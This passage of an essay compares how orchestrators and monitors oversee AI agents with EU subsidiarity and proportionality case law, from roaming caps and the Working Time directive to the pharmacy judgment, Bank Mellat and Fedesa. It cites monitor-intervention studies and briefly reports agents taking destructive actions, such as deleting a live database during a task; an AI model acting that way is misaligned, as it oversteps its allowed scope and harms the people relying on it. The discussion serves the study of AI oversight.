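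Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on the same alarms. Restarting the stronger agent from scratch added 0.2 points. Restarting it with the option of reusing the code edits from the interrupted run added 5.2 points, though it used more computing. False alarms also did less harm when the edits were preserved. Of the sound runs that the monitor stopped by mistake, 8.8% ended in failure when the agent could reuse the edits, compared with 27.5% when it restarted from scratch.

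Jain and Vedam (2026) calculate in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that a monitor with 90% accuracy can change the success rate by anything from −5 to +35 points, depending on how often a restarted run succeeds. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would fail, and the monitor is right about 90% of the failing runs and 90% of the sound ones. It restarts 45 failing runs and 5 sound ones. If restarts never succeed, it loses 5 runs and rescues none. If they succeed 80% of the time, it rescues 36 and loses 1.

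Specific feedback seems to help more than a general warning. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge whether intervening would help and to suggest a specific correction before the agent acts. On 50 programming tasks, the critic raised the number solved from 15 to 22, with eight recoveries and one disruption. At those rates, intervening helps if the agent alone would fail more than about 23% of tasks, and this agent failed 70%. On the same tasks, a version of SWE-PRM produced one recovery and six disruptions.

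False alarms may almost disappear when software can check a result directly. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used programs that recompute an agent's stated total from the data it received. Taking a faulty run back a few steps and naming the failed check rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% for trying again. It broke no correct runs, and overall success rose from 52% to 73%. The tasks were simple and had totals that a program could verify, which many tasks lack.

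Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, found that the chance of recovery depends heavily on whether the failure leaves a visible error. On a version of HotPotQA that supplies the relevant text, feeding errors back to a small agent and letting it retry fixed 63.5% of failures with a visible error and 1.8% of those without. Much of this recovery came from fixing badly formatted answers. An orchestrator therefore has a better reason to intervene when it can point to a failed test than when it has only a high risk score.

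### What the success rate leaves out

The Writer experiment tested two deliberately simple interventions on three models that have since been surpassed. It used only 30 GAIA tasks, too few to reliably detect changes smaller than about 12 points, so MiniMax-M2.1's loss is the only clear result on that benchmark.

More capable agents fail less often, so an overseer has fewer failures to fix and more successes to disrupt. In an extreme case from *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a robot succeeded 124 times for every failure, so disrupting 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. *RESCUE* (2026) likewise found no clear evidence that any of the robot monitors it tested on strong systems was better than never intervening. But newer agents may make better use of corrections. The critic built by Zhao and colleagues raised the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 from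 60% to 66%, although the difference was only three tasks.

The formula also gives every recovered or disrupted run the same weight. If rescuing one run is worth *w* times as much as avoiding one disruption, intervening is worthwhile when *w*·*p*·*r* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*d*. For the set of HotPotQA questions with 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, that requires *w* to be greater than 11/7, about 1.6. There is no obvious reason to value a rescued trivia answer that highly, but preventing a failed deployment that takes a shop offline could easily be worth hundreds of spoiled test runs.

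Even this version of the formula depends on what counts as success. If an agent repairs a login error but deletes a company's database in the process, a benchmark that checks only the login will record a success. If an overseer stopped the agent before the deletion, the formula would count that as a disruption.

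## Vodafone and the EU test for acting at the higher level

The critic in the Writer experiment intervened whenever it predicted failure, whether or not intervening was likely to help. The European Union's subsidiarity test, in Article 5(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, requires the overseer to consider both whether the lower level will fall short and whether intervening would help. The European Parliament calls these two parts necessity (the member states, including their regional and local governments, cannot do enough) and added value (the Union can do better because of the action's scale or effects).

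Either part of the test can hold without the other. If a country inspects its restaurants well enough and Union inspectors would be slightly more thorough, there is added value but no necessity, and the Union should leave inspections to the country. If a plant disease is spreading everywhere and nobody knows how to treat it, the member states cannot do enough, but neither can the Union. Both parts hold when a factory in one country pollutes a river that supplies the next country's drinking water. The country downstream has no power over the factory, and the country upstream has little reason to spend money on its neighbour's water.

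An older protocol to the treaties, *Protocol (No 30)* (1997), in the Official Journal of the European Communities, gave guidelines for recognising such cases. Lawmakers had to consider whether the issue had cross-border aspects that member states could not regulate satisfactorily, whether inaction would conflict with the treaty or significantly damage member states' interests, and whether common action would bring clear benefits. The current version, *Protocol (No 2)* (2016), in the Official Journal of the European Union, drops the guidelines but still requires whoever drafts a law to use qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators to support the claim that the Union can do better. The draft should also come with a detailed statement that includes its financial impact. The European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, must consult widely first, except in cases of exceptional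 urgency, when it must explain why it did not.

High prices in every member state show that there is a problem, but they don't show that the Union is better placed than the member states to solve it. The dispute over mobile phone charges was largely about this difference.

### The roaming price caps

When a British customer used a mobile phone in Spain, a Spanish network carried the call and charged the customer's British operator a wholesale price. The operator then charged the customer a retail price. In 2007 the European Community, the part of the Union that then made most of its laws, capped both prices for calls between member states.

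Vodafone, Telefónica O2, T-Mobile and Orange challenged the caps before the High Court of England and Wales, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to the Court's summary of its judgment, *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the average retail price was €1.15 a minute when the caps came in, more than five times the actual cost of the wholesale service.

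The companies objected most strongly to the retail caps. They argued that competition would make operators pass a lower wholesale price on to customers, and that national regulators could step in where it didn't. Under their proposal, the Community would have handled the cross-border part of the problem and the member states the rest.

The Court dealt with this mainly under proportionality, asking whether a milder measure would have been enough. It accepted that lower wholesale prices might not reach customers, because few people choose an operator for its roaming charges. Capping wholesale prices alone would also have had no direct and immediate effect for consumers. The Court gave the Commission credit for comparing the options of regulating wholesale prices, retail prices or both before it made its proposal.

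The part of the judgment on subsidiarity is much shorter. Of its eight paragraphs, four set out the law, three apply it and one concludes. The Court relied on the link between retail and wholesale prices. Lowering retail charges without affecting wholesale costs could disrupt the roaming market across the Community, so the legislature "could legitimately take the view" that it had to regulate both.

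In an invented example, the British regulator caps the retail price at 40 cents a minute while the Spanish network charges the British operator 45 cents. The operator loses 5 cents on every minute and may stop offering the service or raise its other prices. The British regulator cannot make the Spanish network charge less. The Spanish regulator can, but it has little reason to do so because most of the savings would go to foreign operators and their customers.

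This is a strong argument for a Community cap on wholesale prices, but a weaker one for a Community cap on retail prices. If the Community limited the wholesale price to 25 cents, the British regulator could impose its own retail cap of 40 cents without forcing the operator to sell at a loss. Because the prices are linked, whoever sets one must take account of the other, but that link doesn't require the same authority to set both.

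The better evidence on the first part of the test is in the Court's discussion of whether the Community had the power to legislate at all. Public authorities had seen high roaming charges as a persistent problem, and the Court noted that attempts to lower them under the existing legal framework had failed. Member states were under pressure to act, and they seemed likely to adopt differing retail caps that left wholesale prices alone. The legislature therefore had a specific reason to expect further national attempts to cause trouble. It had less evidence on how national retail caps would have worked once a Community wholesale cap was in place.

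The Court also took into account that the caps were temporary. Under the 1997 protocol, Community action could expand when circumstances required and had to shrink or stop when it was no longer justified. An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider whether to continue. The caps were originally due to expire on 30 June 2010, three weeks after the judgment, but the legislature had already prolonged them to 2012 and extended the rules to text messages and data. Further regulations followed, and the current one, from 2022, bans roaming surcharges within the Union, with some exceptions.

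### A shorter answer in the Working Time case

In the roaming judgment, the Court at least gave a reason why separate national measures might fail. It had offered much less in *United Kingdom v Council* (1996), usually called the Working Time case. The case concerned a directive, a law that member states must implement through their own rules. The directive limited the average working week to 48 hours and required eleven consecutive hours of rest a day and four weeks of paid leave a year. The British government had lost the vote in the Council, where ministers from the member states adopt laws. On the day of the ruling, the trade secretary, Ian Lang, told Parliament that the majority had forced the directive on the country (Hansard, 1996).

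Britain argued that the Council had not shown that working hours raised cross-border problems that national laws could not handle, or that common rules would bring clear benefits. The Court replied that the treaty gave the Council the task of raising health and safety standards through harmonisation, which means bringing national rules closer together. The Court said that once the Council had decided that standards needed to improve and that national rules needed harmonising, achieving this "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". Britain raised the point again later in its case, and the Court rejected it "at the outset".

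The reasoning is close to circular. No member state can harmonise the laws of all the others, so if harmonisation is the aim, the first part of the test is always met. If the aim is to ensure workers get enough rest, each country can pass its own law, and the Council must explain why those laws would not be enough. One possible explanation is that governments keep hours long for fear that firms elsewhere will undercut their own. That would be a real cross-border problem, but the Court did not rely on it in its answer on subsidiarity.

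In fairness to the Court, Britain had said it was not pleading a breach of subsidiarity as a separate ground. The directive also set only minimum standards, allowed many exceptions and left most details to the member states.

Britain did win one point. The directive said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday, and the Court annulled that sentence because the Council had not explained why Sunday had more to do with workers' health than any other day. The problem was the legal basis, not subsidiarity, because the treaty article the Council had relied on covered only health and safety. But the ruling shows that judges can require lawmakers to give a reason without deciding for themselves which day people should rest.

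### The advance check by national parliaments

Protocol No 2, in force since 2009, gives national parliaments eight weeks from receiving a draft law to send a reasoned opinion explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, split equally between its chambers if it has two.

The national parliaments of the 27 member states have 54 votes in total. Objections amounting to a third of these votes (18) trigger a "yellow card", which requires the institution behind the draft to review it and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it. For police cooperation and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter, or 14 votes. Under the Union's ordinary legislative procedure, a majority of 28 triggers an "orange card". If the Commission then keeps its proposal, either 55% of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can end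 it on grounds of subsidiarity.

Parliaments have never issued an orange card. The European Parliament counts three yellow cards:

| Date | Proposal | Objections | Commission's response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | "Monti II", on the right to strike and the freedom to do business across borders | 12 of 40 parliaments or chambers | Withdrew it, while denying any breach | No law |
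| October 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 14 chambers in 11 countries | Kept it, finding no breach | A group of member states set up the office in 2017 |
| May 2016 | Revised rules for workers posted to another country | 14 chambers in 11 countries | Kept it, arguing that posting workers is cross-border by definition | Law in 2018 |

Twelve of 40 is less than a third, but the rule counts votes, and some of those 12 were single-chamber parliaments with two each.

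The table makes the check look weak, since the Commission did not accept the objection in any of the three cases. The withdrawal of Monti II in 2012 may not show that the check worked, because the proposal needed the agreement of every government in the Council and opposition on that scale would probably have blocked it anyway. Still, the parliaments obtained a fresh review each time, and the Commission gave extensive reasons for keeping the 2016 proposal. But the claim that posting workers is cross-border by definition answers only part of the objection, because the countries involved may still be able to regulate a cross-border activity adequately.

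Institut Delors (2018), a think tank, points out that the check covers only draft legislative acts, not the many other decisions that EU institutions take. In a 2021 resolution, the European Parliament complained that tight deadlines left national parliaments spending too much effort on technical and legal assessments and too little on political discussion. It has since called for extending the deadline from eight weeks to twelve, and for a "green card" that would let national parliaments suggest laws as well as object to them. The number of reasoned opinions rose from 9 in 2020 to 34 in 2022, but no proposal since 2016 has drawn enough of them to trigger a yellow card.

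### Whether the Court polices the principle

The Court of Justice has apparently never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. A working paper published by the European Parliament in 2021 found no such case, and none seems to have followed. On 12 November 2026 the Court dismissed seven Polish actions against climate laws, including the rule that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. According to the Court's press release, *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), Poland argued in particular that many of the laws mainly concerned tax or national energy supply and so required a unanimous vote in the Council. This argument, like much of the Working Time case, was about procedure and legal basis.

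The French National Assembly raised subsidiarity before the Court more directly in August 2024, when it became the first national parliament to bring an action under Protocol No 2. It challenged a regulation on asylum and migration that obliges member states to support those under migratory pressure and sets up a system for relocating asylum seekers. Sixty of the Assembly's 577 deputies can require such an action. Courthouse News reports that Marine Le Pen and 87 other members of parliament initiated this one, and that the French authorities had a constitutional duty to forward it.

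Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court independently, recommended in June 2026 that it dismiss the case. According to the Court's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), she found only one of the Assembly's five claims admissible, the claim that member states could have managed the arrival of asylum seekers more effectively than the Union. The other four disputed the Union's power to act, the cost of the scheme or its usefulness, which she considered separate questions. On the admissible claim, she thought the legislature's reasons were sound and found that the Assembly had offered nothing to refute them. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges, and *Case C-553/24*, the legal journal eucrim's record of the proceedings, still listed no judgment in August 2026.

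Critics see the absence of annulments as a failure to enforce subsidiarity. *How to sharpen a dull sword*, written before the current protocol took effect, asked why subsidiarity had played such a minor role in the Court's decisions. The Working Time case supports the criticism, because the Court let the Council describe its aim as uniformity, which settled in advance whether action at the higher level was needed. If the higher level can always pass the test this way, the test doesn't protect the lower level.

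The Court's defence is that judges should not remake political decisions. In the Working Time judgment, it said that it reviews a law's legality, not its expediency, and that social policy involves choices and complex assessments for which the Council needs wide discretion. It would step in only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of that discretion. The member states also take part in the decision through their ministers in the Council, which gives them some protection as a group but not much to a country that loses the vote, as Britain did.

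The second part of the subsidiarity test is also difficult for judges because it requires them to forecast what would happen under national laws and under a common one. In the Polish cases, the Court refused to choose a law's legal basis according to its likely effects, because any advance assessment of them is speculative. If a court replaced the legislature's forecast with its own, the court's forecast would not obviously be more accurate.

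But deference has a different result here than in the European Court of Human Rights, which leaves national authorities some room for judgment. When the Court of Justice defers to the EU legislature, the higher level's intervention stands.

The lack of annulments doesn't show how well the principle works, either. The Court may be letting unjustified laws through, or the prospect of objections may be stopping officials from proposing them, and nobody can count the laws that officials never proposed. According to the European Parliament, the Draghi report, a 2024 study of Europe's economy, noted that national parliaments seldom use their powers to challenge proposals and called for an inquiry into why.

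Checking the legislature's reasons is a more promising task for judges than repeating its forecast. In a 2016 case brought by the tobacco company Philip Morris, the Court said that it must verify whether the legislature was entitled to conclude, from a detailed statement, that the Union could do better. But it added that judges should also consider the law's context, so a law may survive even if its text gives thin reasons. Ćapeta would ask more of the institutions. She argues that harmonisation is a tool and should not be a law's goal, and that the institutions should explain why the particular law needs Union action. She wants that explanation tailored to the law, so that they have to think about the question and the Court can judge whether their answer is reasonable.

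Applied to the Working Time directive, her approach would have made the Council explain why national limits on working hours were not enough. The outcome might have been the same, since the Council might have had a good answer. An institution could also still decide first and write its reasons afterwards. But opponents can test a specific reason, unlike a statement that common rules require common action.

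### The German court and the bond purchases

In its PSPP judgment of 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court claimed the power to review the Union's acts itself if the Court of Justice reviews them too lightly. PSPP stands for the Public Sector Purchase Programme, under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, since 2015 to bring inflation back up towards 2%.

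A group of Germans complained that the programme went beyond the bank's powers. The German court asked the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018 in the *Weiss* case. The German judges then decided, by seven votes to one, that this ruling was so poorly reasoned that it did not bind them. They objected that the Court of Justice had looked only for manifest errors and had not weighed the programme's effects on matters such as savings, pensions and house prices. Unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed these effects, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part.

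The case concerned proportionality. The subsidiarity test did not apply because monetary policy for the euro is an exclusive power of the Union. But the German judges used proportionality for a similar purpose, to keep the ECB from moving into economic policy, which remains mainly with the member states.

Three days later, the Court of Justice responded in a press release that it alone can rule that an act of an EU institution breaches EU law. This makes practical sense, because if national courts could each decide whether the ECB had exceeded its powers, the same programme might be lawful in France and unlawful in Germany, and a common currency could hardly work that way. The German court argues that member states gave the Union only certain powers, and that if an EU institution has the last word on how far those powers extend, the states have no independent protection against their gradual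 expansion. The German court limits its own claim by consulting the Court of Justice first and intervening only when a breach is obvious and serious.

Neither court conceded the principle. In response to the German ruling, the ECB supplied documents that explained more fully how it had weighed the programme's effects. The German government and parliament found them sufficient, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds. In 2021 the German court rejected applications to enforce its judgment further. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government formally recognised the authority of the Court of Justice.

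To avoid such standoffs, the 2021 working paper proposes that an independent chamber of the presidents of national constitutional courts hear subsidiarity cases. The chamber is meant to overcome what the paper calls a political bias, according to the European Parliament. Judges from the member states would then make one decision together instead of each claiming the right to make their own, though they might also be biased, in favour of national powers. The Parliament has called for stronger judicial review of subsidiarity, and in November 2025 it reaffirmed the principle's importance by 337 votes to 245, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved*.

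Any overseer could be asked what evidence from the particular case justifies its intervention and who else can check that evidence, as Britain asked the Council and the German judges asked the ECB.

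## The pharmacy judgment and Bank Mellat: choosing the mildest measure that works

Even when a higher authority may act, proportionality limits how far it may go. Courts usually divide the principle into four steps. Suppose a town wants to stop its bars from keeping residents awake.

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must have an acceptable purpose. Letting residents sleep is one, but protecting the mayor's own bar from competition is not.
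2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve the aim. An earlier closing time may make the nights quieter, while a ban on morning deliveries won't.
3. **Necessity.** No milder measure would do as well. If closing the terraces at eleven would quieten the street as much as closing the bars, the town must leave the bars open.
4. **Balance.** The gain must justify the harm. Shutting every bar for good may be the only way to get complete silence, but complete silence isn't worth that many livelihoods.

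The third step excludes fewer measures than it seems to, because it rules out a measure only when a milder one works equally well. If closing the terraces removes nine-tenths of the noise and closing the bars removes all of it, closing the terraces is less effective, so closing the bars passes the necessity test. The court must then decide at the fourth step whether removing the last tenth of the noise justifies the lost business.

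### A refused licence in Bavaria

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958), usually called the pharmacy judgment, is the leading German case on restricting an occupation. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan publishes a full Chinese translation, *關於「職業自由（工作權）」之判決*, which includes the facts and the evidence.

In July 1956 a pharmacist, qualified since 1940, applied to open a pharmacy in the Bavarian town of Traunreut. Bavarian law allowed a new pharmacy only if it served the public interest in the supply of medicines, was financially secure, and would not weaken neighbouring pharmacies so much that they could no longer operate properly.

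The authorities refused. They considered one pharmacy enough for Traunreut's roughly 6,000 people and thought a pharmacy needed 7,000 to 8,000 to survive. They expected the existing pharmacy to lose 40% of its sales, and said struggling pharmacies were more inclined to hand out drugs without a prescription. They also wanted to save the applicant from a bad investment.

Article 12 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees the free choice of an occupation and allows the law to regulate how people practise it. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the two as parts of a single freedom, with stricter conditions the more a law affects the choice itself. It distinguished three levels:

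| What the law restricts | Example | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| How people practise | Opening hours | Reasonable considerations of the common good |
| Entry, through conditions an applicant can meet | A pharmacy degree | Protection of an important public interest, with demands in proportion to the needs of the job |
| Entry, through conditions outside the applicant's control | A limit on the number of pharmacies | A serious danger to a paramount public interest, either provable or highly probable |

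The legislature has to use the level that interferes least with the choice of occupation. It may go up a level only if it can show that measures at the level below would very probably fail to control the danger.

The third level needs the strongest evidence partly because a fully qualified applicant can do nothing to satisfy the condition. The court also found it hard to see how one more competent pharmacist would harm the public. When the link between a restriction and its aim is so unclear, there is a greater risk that the real motive is something else. The obvious suspicion was that the law was meant to protect existing pharmacies from competition. The American law professor Currie notes in *Lochner Abroad* (1989) that the court said this motive could "never" justify keeping someone out of an occupation.

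An orchestrator has similar options, though this is only an analogy. It can tell the coding agent to run the tests after every edit, which regulates how the agent works. It can require the agent to pass a check before changing the program, a condition the agent can meet. Or it can keep the agent off the task however well it works, perhaps because similar agents have failed. An agent has no career to lose, so the court's main reason for strictness doesn't apply. But shutting out an agent that works well still loses the work it would have done, and it's often hard to show that this prevents errors.

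### Why the Bavarian law failed

The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that public health was a paramount interest and that it depended on a proper supply of medicines. But it rejected Bavaria's prediction that, without the restriction, a great many new pharmacies would open and compete fiercely, pharmacists short of money would then neglect their duties, and the public would take too many pills.

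The judges heard experts on each part of this prediction. The American occupation authorities had imposed free entry in Bavaria after the war. In that period 436 pharmacies opened, compared with 768 before, and none went out of business. At the end of 1955 there was one pharmacy for every 7,282 people, which was within the range the Bavarian authorities considered best. Opening a pharmacy cost at least 50,000 marks, so pharmacists had good reason to study the local market first. Switzerland also allowed free entry, and the head of its health office persuaded the court that public health there was not in danger.

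The court was also unconvinced that competition would corrupt the profession. One expert had seen no marked increase in misconduct even among pharmacies close to bankruptcy. Doctors faced the same temptation and could do more direct harm, but Bavaria did not limit the number of doctors for that reason.

The law was also inconsistent. If financially weak pharmacies were dangerous, the authorities should have checked a pharmacy's finances whenever someone bought or inherited it, but they checked only new ones. They had even offered the applicant an existing country pharmacy with annual sales of about 55,000 marks, less than he expected to make in Traunreut.

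Bavaria pointed out that in thirteen months it had approved 46 new pharmacies and refused only six. So few refusals made the restriction look mild, but they were also less likely to be doing much for public health.

The evidence from the occupation years was weaker than the court's conclusion suggests. The judges discounted the rapid growth in the number of pharmacies, since few had opened during the war and refugees had greatly increased the population. But the same unusual demand, together with an economic boom, may explain why so many new pharmacies survived. The Swiss evidence and the law's inconsistency support the decision better.

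Even if the dangers had been real, Bavaria had not tried all the milder measures. The court mentioned closer supervision of drug manufacturers, since they made about 80% of the medicines pharmacies sold. It also suggested limits on advertising, stronger professional discipline and fewer obligations to stock and test medicines, which would reduce the financial pressure on small pharmacies. If small pharmacies were failing because grocers sold medicines too, the law could reserve those medicines for pharmacies.

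Some of these measures needed federal legislation, which Bavaria could not pass. But the court treated the federation and the states as a unit here, so neither could justify a harsher restriction by saying that only the other could adopt a milder one.

An orchestrator can be in Bavaria's position. In Claude Code, it cannot change a subagent's permissions, but the user can. If a narrower permission would solve the problem, the orchestrator should ask the user for it before terminating the agent. Asking works when the decision can wait, as a law on pharmacies could. If a harmful command will run within seconds and nobody is there to answer, the orchestrator has to use its own powers.

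The court struck down the restriction and annulled the refusal. It did not tell Bavaria which of the milder measures to adopt, and said it would accept the legislature's assessments and experience unless it could refute them. According to the textbook *Apothekenrecht*, German authorities still don't ask whether an area needs another pharmacy, and a pharmacist cannot take legal action to stop a colleague from opening next door. Some other European countries limit pharmacies by population or area.

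Currie lists later cases in which the court struck down some restrictions and upheld others. It rejected a rule limiting taxi licences to cases of special need, and a ban on wholesome foods that shoppers might confuse with chocolate, a problem that a clear label could presumably have solved. But it upheld a compulsory retirement age for midwives, as well as limits on building flour mills, which it stressed were a temporary response to a serious glut. Some restrictions on entry therefore survived the stricter test.

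### One bank out of several

On 9 October 2009 the British Treasury made an order against Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order took effect three days later and, according to UKSC Blog's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (Nos 1 and 2)*, barred everyone in the UK financial sector from starting or continuing any business with the bank.

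The bank lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, then won in the Supreme Court. Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, set out the proportionality test as four questions. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure? Given the severity of its consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

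These questions are close to the four steps above, except that the first covers the aim's importance as well as its legitimacy. Lord Reed, who dissented on the result, worded the third question more carefully, asking whether a milder measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the aim. In the example of the bars, this wording would let a court find at the third step that closing the terraces was good enough, even though a tenth of the noise remained. He also warned against pressing the question too far, because an imaginative judge can nearly always think of something slightly milder.

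In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a five-to-four majority of the UK Supreme Court objected that the Treasury's order targeted a single bank, according to the summary of the judgment. The trial judge had found that the risk came from banking in general. Iran's weapons programme could use any bank with access to London, so comparable banks posed the same risk. The majority therefore found it arbitrary and irrational to single out Bank Mellat, and found the harm to the bank out of proportion to anything the order could be expected to achieve. The Treasury's case in court also differed from the one ministers had made to Parliament, and partly contradicted it.

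The problem with the Treasury's measure was that it would achieve little, not that the Treasury had overlooked a milder one. Excluding one bank is milder than excluding all of them, but it does little if customers can take the same business to another. The same can happen with agents. Suppose five subordinate agents can read a file containing a powerful token, and the orchestrator removes only one agent's access. The other four can still misuse the token. Removing the token from the file would be more effective and would interfere less with the agents' work.

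The four dissenting judges thought the Treasury deserved wide discretion in such matters. They believed there were good reasons for leaving out the other Iranian banks, and that the facts showed the choice of Bank Mellat was not arbitrary. They did not think the Treasury's change of explanation was decisive.

This argument has considerable force. A government that had to act against every source of a risk or none would often have to choose between a measure that is too harsh and doing nothing. Closing one route can also make the others slower or more expensive to use. The argument's strength depends on how easily business could move to another bank, which ministers and their officials were probably better placed to judge than the court. But on the trial judge's findings, the Treasury had not identified a difference between the banks that explained its choice.

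### The right to be heard first

The UK Supreme Court also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before making the order. The statute did not mention such a right, but the majority derived it from the common law. Under the common law, fairness requires a hearing for someone a measure specifically targets, unless the statute rules a hearing out, or consulting the person would be impractical or would defeat the measure's purpose.

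Neither practical exception applied. A warning would not have helped the bank to evade the order, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily afterwards. Secrecy did not prevent a hearing either, because the Treasury could have disclosed in advance what it later had to disclose in court. The order took effect at once and could last up to 28 days without Parliament's approval. The bank could apply to the High Court once it was in force, but the damage would already have begun.

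The three dissenters replied that Parliament had designed a detailed procedure, which let those affected go to court afterwards but gave them no right to be heard beforehand. They thought the omission understandable in the circumstances where such orders might be needed, and feared that deciding case by case whom to consult would make things unduly difficult for the Treasury. They accepted that consultation would improve administration, but did not think judges should rewrite Parliament's scheme to provide it.

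Being heard and being treated proportionately are separate protections, and three of the nine judges thought the Treasury had respected only one of them. Lords Neuberger and Dyson thought the order was proportionate but that the bank should have been heard. Lord Carnwath thought the order was disproportionate but that the Treasury did not have to hear the bank.

An orchestrator has a reason to ask an agent for its reasoning before overriding it, because the agent may know something the orchestrator does not, such as the link between gift vouchers and discount codes in the shop example. Asking takes little effort and could prevent a mistaken correction. Fairness to the agent is not a convincing reason to ask.

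The exceptions matter more with agents than they did with the bank. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for an overseer to wait for an explanation before acting. The overseer could have held the command and then asked for one, because a held command does no damage while the agent answers. The Treasury had no such option, because its order harmed the bank from the first day.

### The hormone ban and a lighter review

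The Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming much less strictly. The Council had adopted the ban in 1988, although scientists disagreed about whether the hormones were harmful. Fedesa, an association of animal medicine makers, and others challenged the ban in the English High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the European Court of Justice set a test that sounds as demanding as the German one. A ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary. The legislature must choose the least onerous of the measures that would work, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

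But the court did not apply each of these steps for itself. Because the treaty gave the Council political responsibility for agricultural policy, the judges would annul a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The challengers argued that the ban would create a black market, that informing consumers would be a milder way to address their worries, and that traders would suffer heavy losses. The court upheld the ban, finding that the Council was entitled to consider labels and information insufficient and that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders.

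The choice of standard probably decided both this case and the pharmacy case. The fear that pharmacists short of money would break the rules was not absurd, so Bavaria's law might well have survived if the German court had looked only for a manifest mistake. The Council would have struggled to meet the pharmacy standard, because it could hardly have proved a danger, or shown that one was highly probable, while scientists disagreed.

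### What makes courts look harder

Part of the difference is how much the measure takes away. A pharmacist can stay in business under a rule about opening hours, while a refused licence can make years of training useless. The German court wanted more evidence for the more severe restriction.

Courts also tend to look more closely at a measure that singles out a named party than at a general rule. The hormone ban covered every farmer, but the Treasury's order covered one bank, and the majority asked what distinguished that bank from others. A general rule gives some protection against arbitrary treatment, because a government that burdens a whole industry has to face objections from all of it.

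Courts review a decision less strictly when it depends on expert forecasts or on political choices that the law assigns to someone else. This is why the Court of Justice deferred to the Council over hormones and working hours, and why the Bank Mellat dissenters deferred to the Treasury. This argument for deference supports respecting a forecast more than it supports accepting a decision made without one. In the pharmacy case, the German court considered Bavaria's forecast but found evidence against it.

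The possible harm should also affect how much evidence an orchestrator needs before an override, and here the pharmacy judgment could mislead it. An overseer held to its standard of a highly probable danger would have had to let the PocketOS deletion go ahead, because nothing in the command showed that the volume held live data. As calculated earlier, a five-minute hold on a deletion can be worthwhile even when the chance of a mistake is tiny, so something closer to the Fedesa standard is enough for a short hold before an irreversible action. A high standard of proof makes more sense for a severe and lasting override, such as barring an agent from all work on storage.

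An orchestrator could apply the two standards in sequence, holding a command on slight evidence while it finds out more, then requiring much better evidence before replacing the agent or changing the rest of its task. If it doesn't find that evidence, it should end the hold, because an indefinite hold would be a severe measure based on slight evidence.

### Weighing things with no common measure

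The fourth step of proportionality is the most disputed. A judge may have to weigh a pharmacist's freedom against public health, and no unit measures both. In a 1988 case about trade between American states, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared this kind of balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly argued that without rational standards, judges balance either arbitrarily or by unthinking habit.

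Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, replied that people can make reasoned comparisons without an exact unit. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he sorts each side's stake into three grades: light, moderate and serious. He argues that requiring tobacco companies to print health warnings on cigarette packets interferes lightly with their freedom, while the health risks of smoking are a serious reason for the requirement. Few people would find that comparison arbitrary, even though commercial freedom and health have no common unit.

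Alexy also gives the grades numbers. A light stake counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. He then allows for uncertainty by multiplying each stake by 1 if the assumptions behind it are reliable, by 1/2 if they are plausible and by 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If the two principles are equally important in general, the comparison is

weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *R*₂)

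where *I*₁ is the interference with the right, *I*₂ is the importance of the aim in the particular case, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliability of the assumptions on each side. A result above 1 favours the right, and a result below 1 favours the measure. If it is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

We can apply Alexy's formula to the pharmacy case, using illustrative grades. Keeping a qualified pharmacist out is a serious and certain interference, so the top of the fraction is 4 × 1. Public health is also a serious matter, but the court thought Bavaria's forecast very weak, so the bottom is 4 × 1/4. The result is 4, and the pharmacist wins. If the forecast had been reliable, the result would have been 1 and the legislature could have kept its law.

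The calculation shows that Bavaria and the court agreed on the importance of health but differed over the forecast. But the numbers are a convention, and changing them can change the result even when the facts stay the same. On Alexy's scale, a serious danger with a plausible forecast ties with a moderate and certain interference, at 2 each. If the grades counted as 1, 2 and 3 instead, the danger would come to 1.5 and the interference would outweigh it. The formula is therefore most useful when the stakes are far apart, and in close cases it can hide a choice that somebody ought to defend openly.

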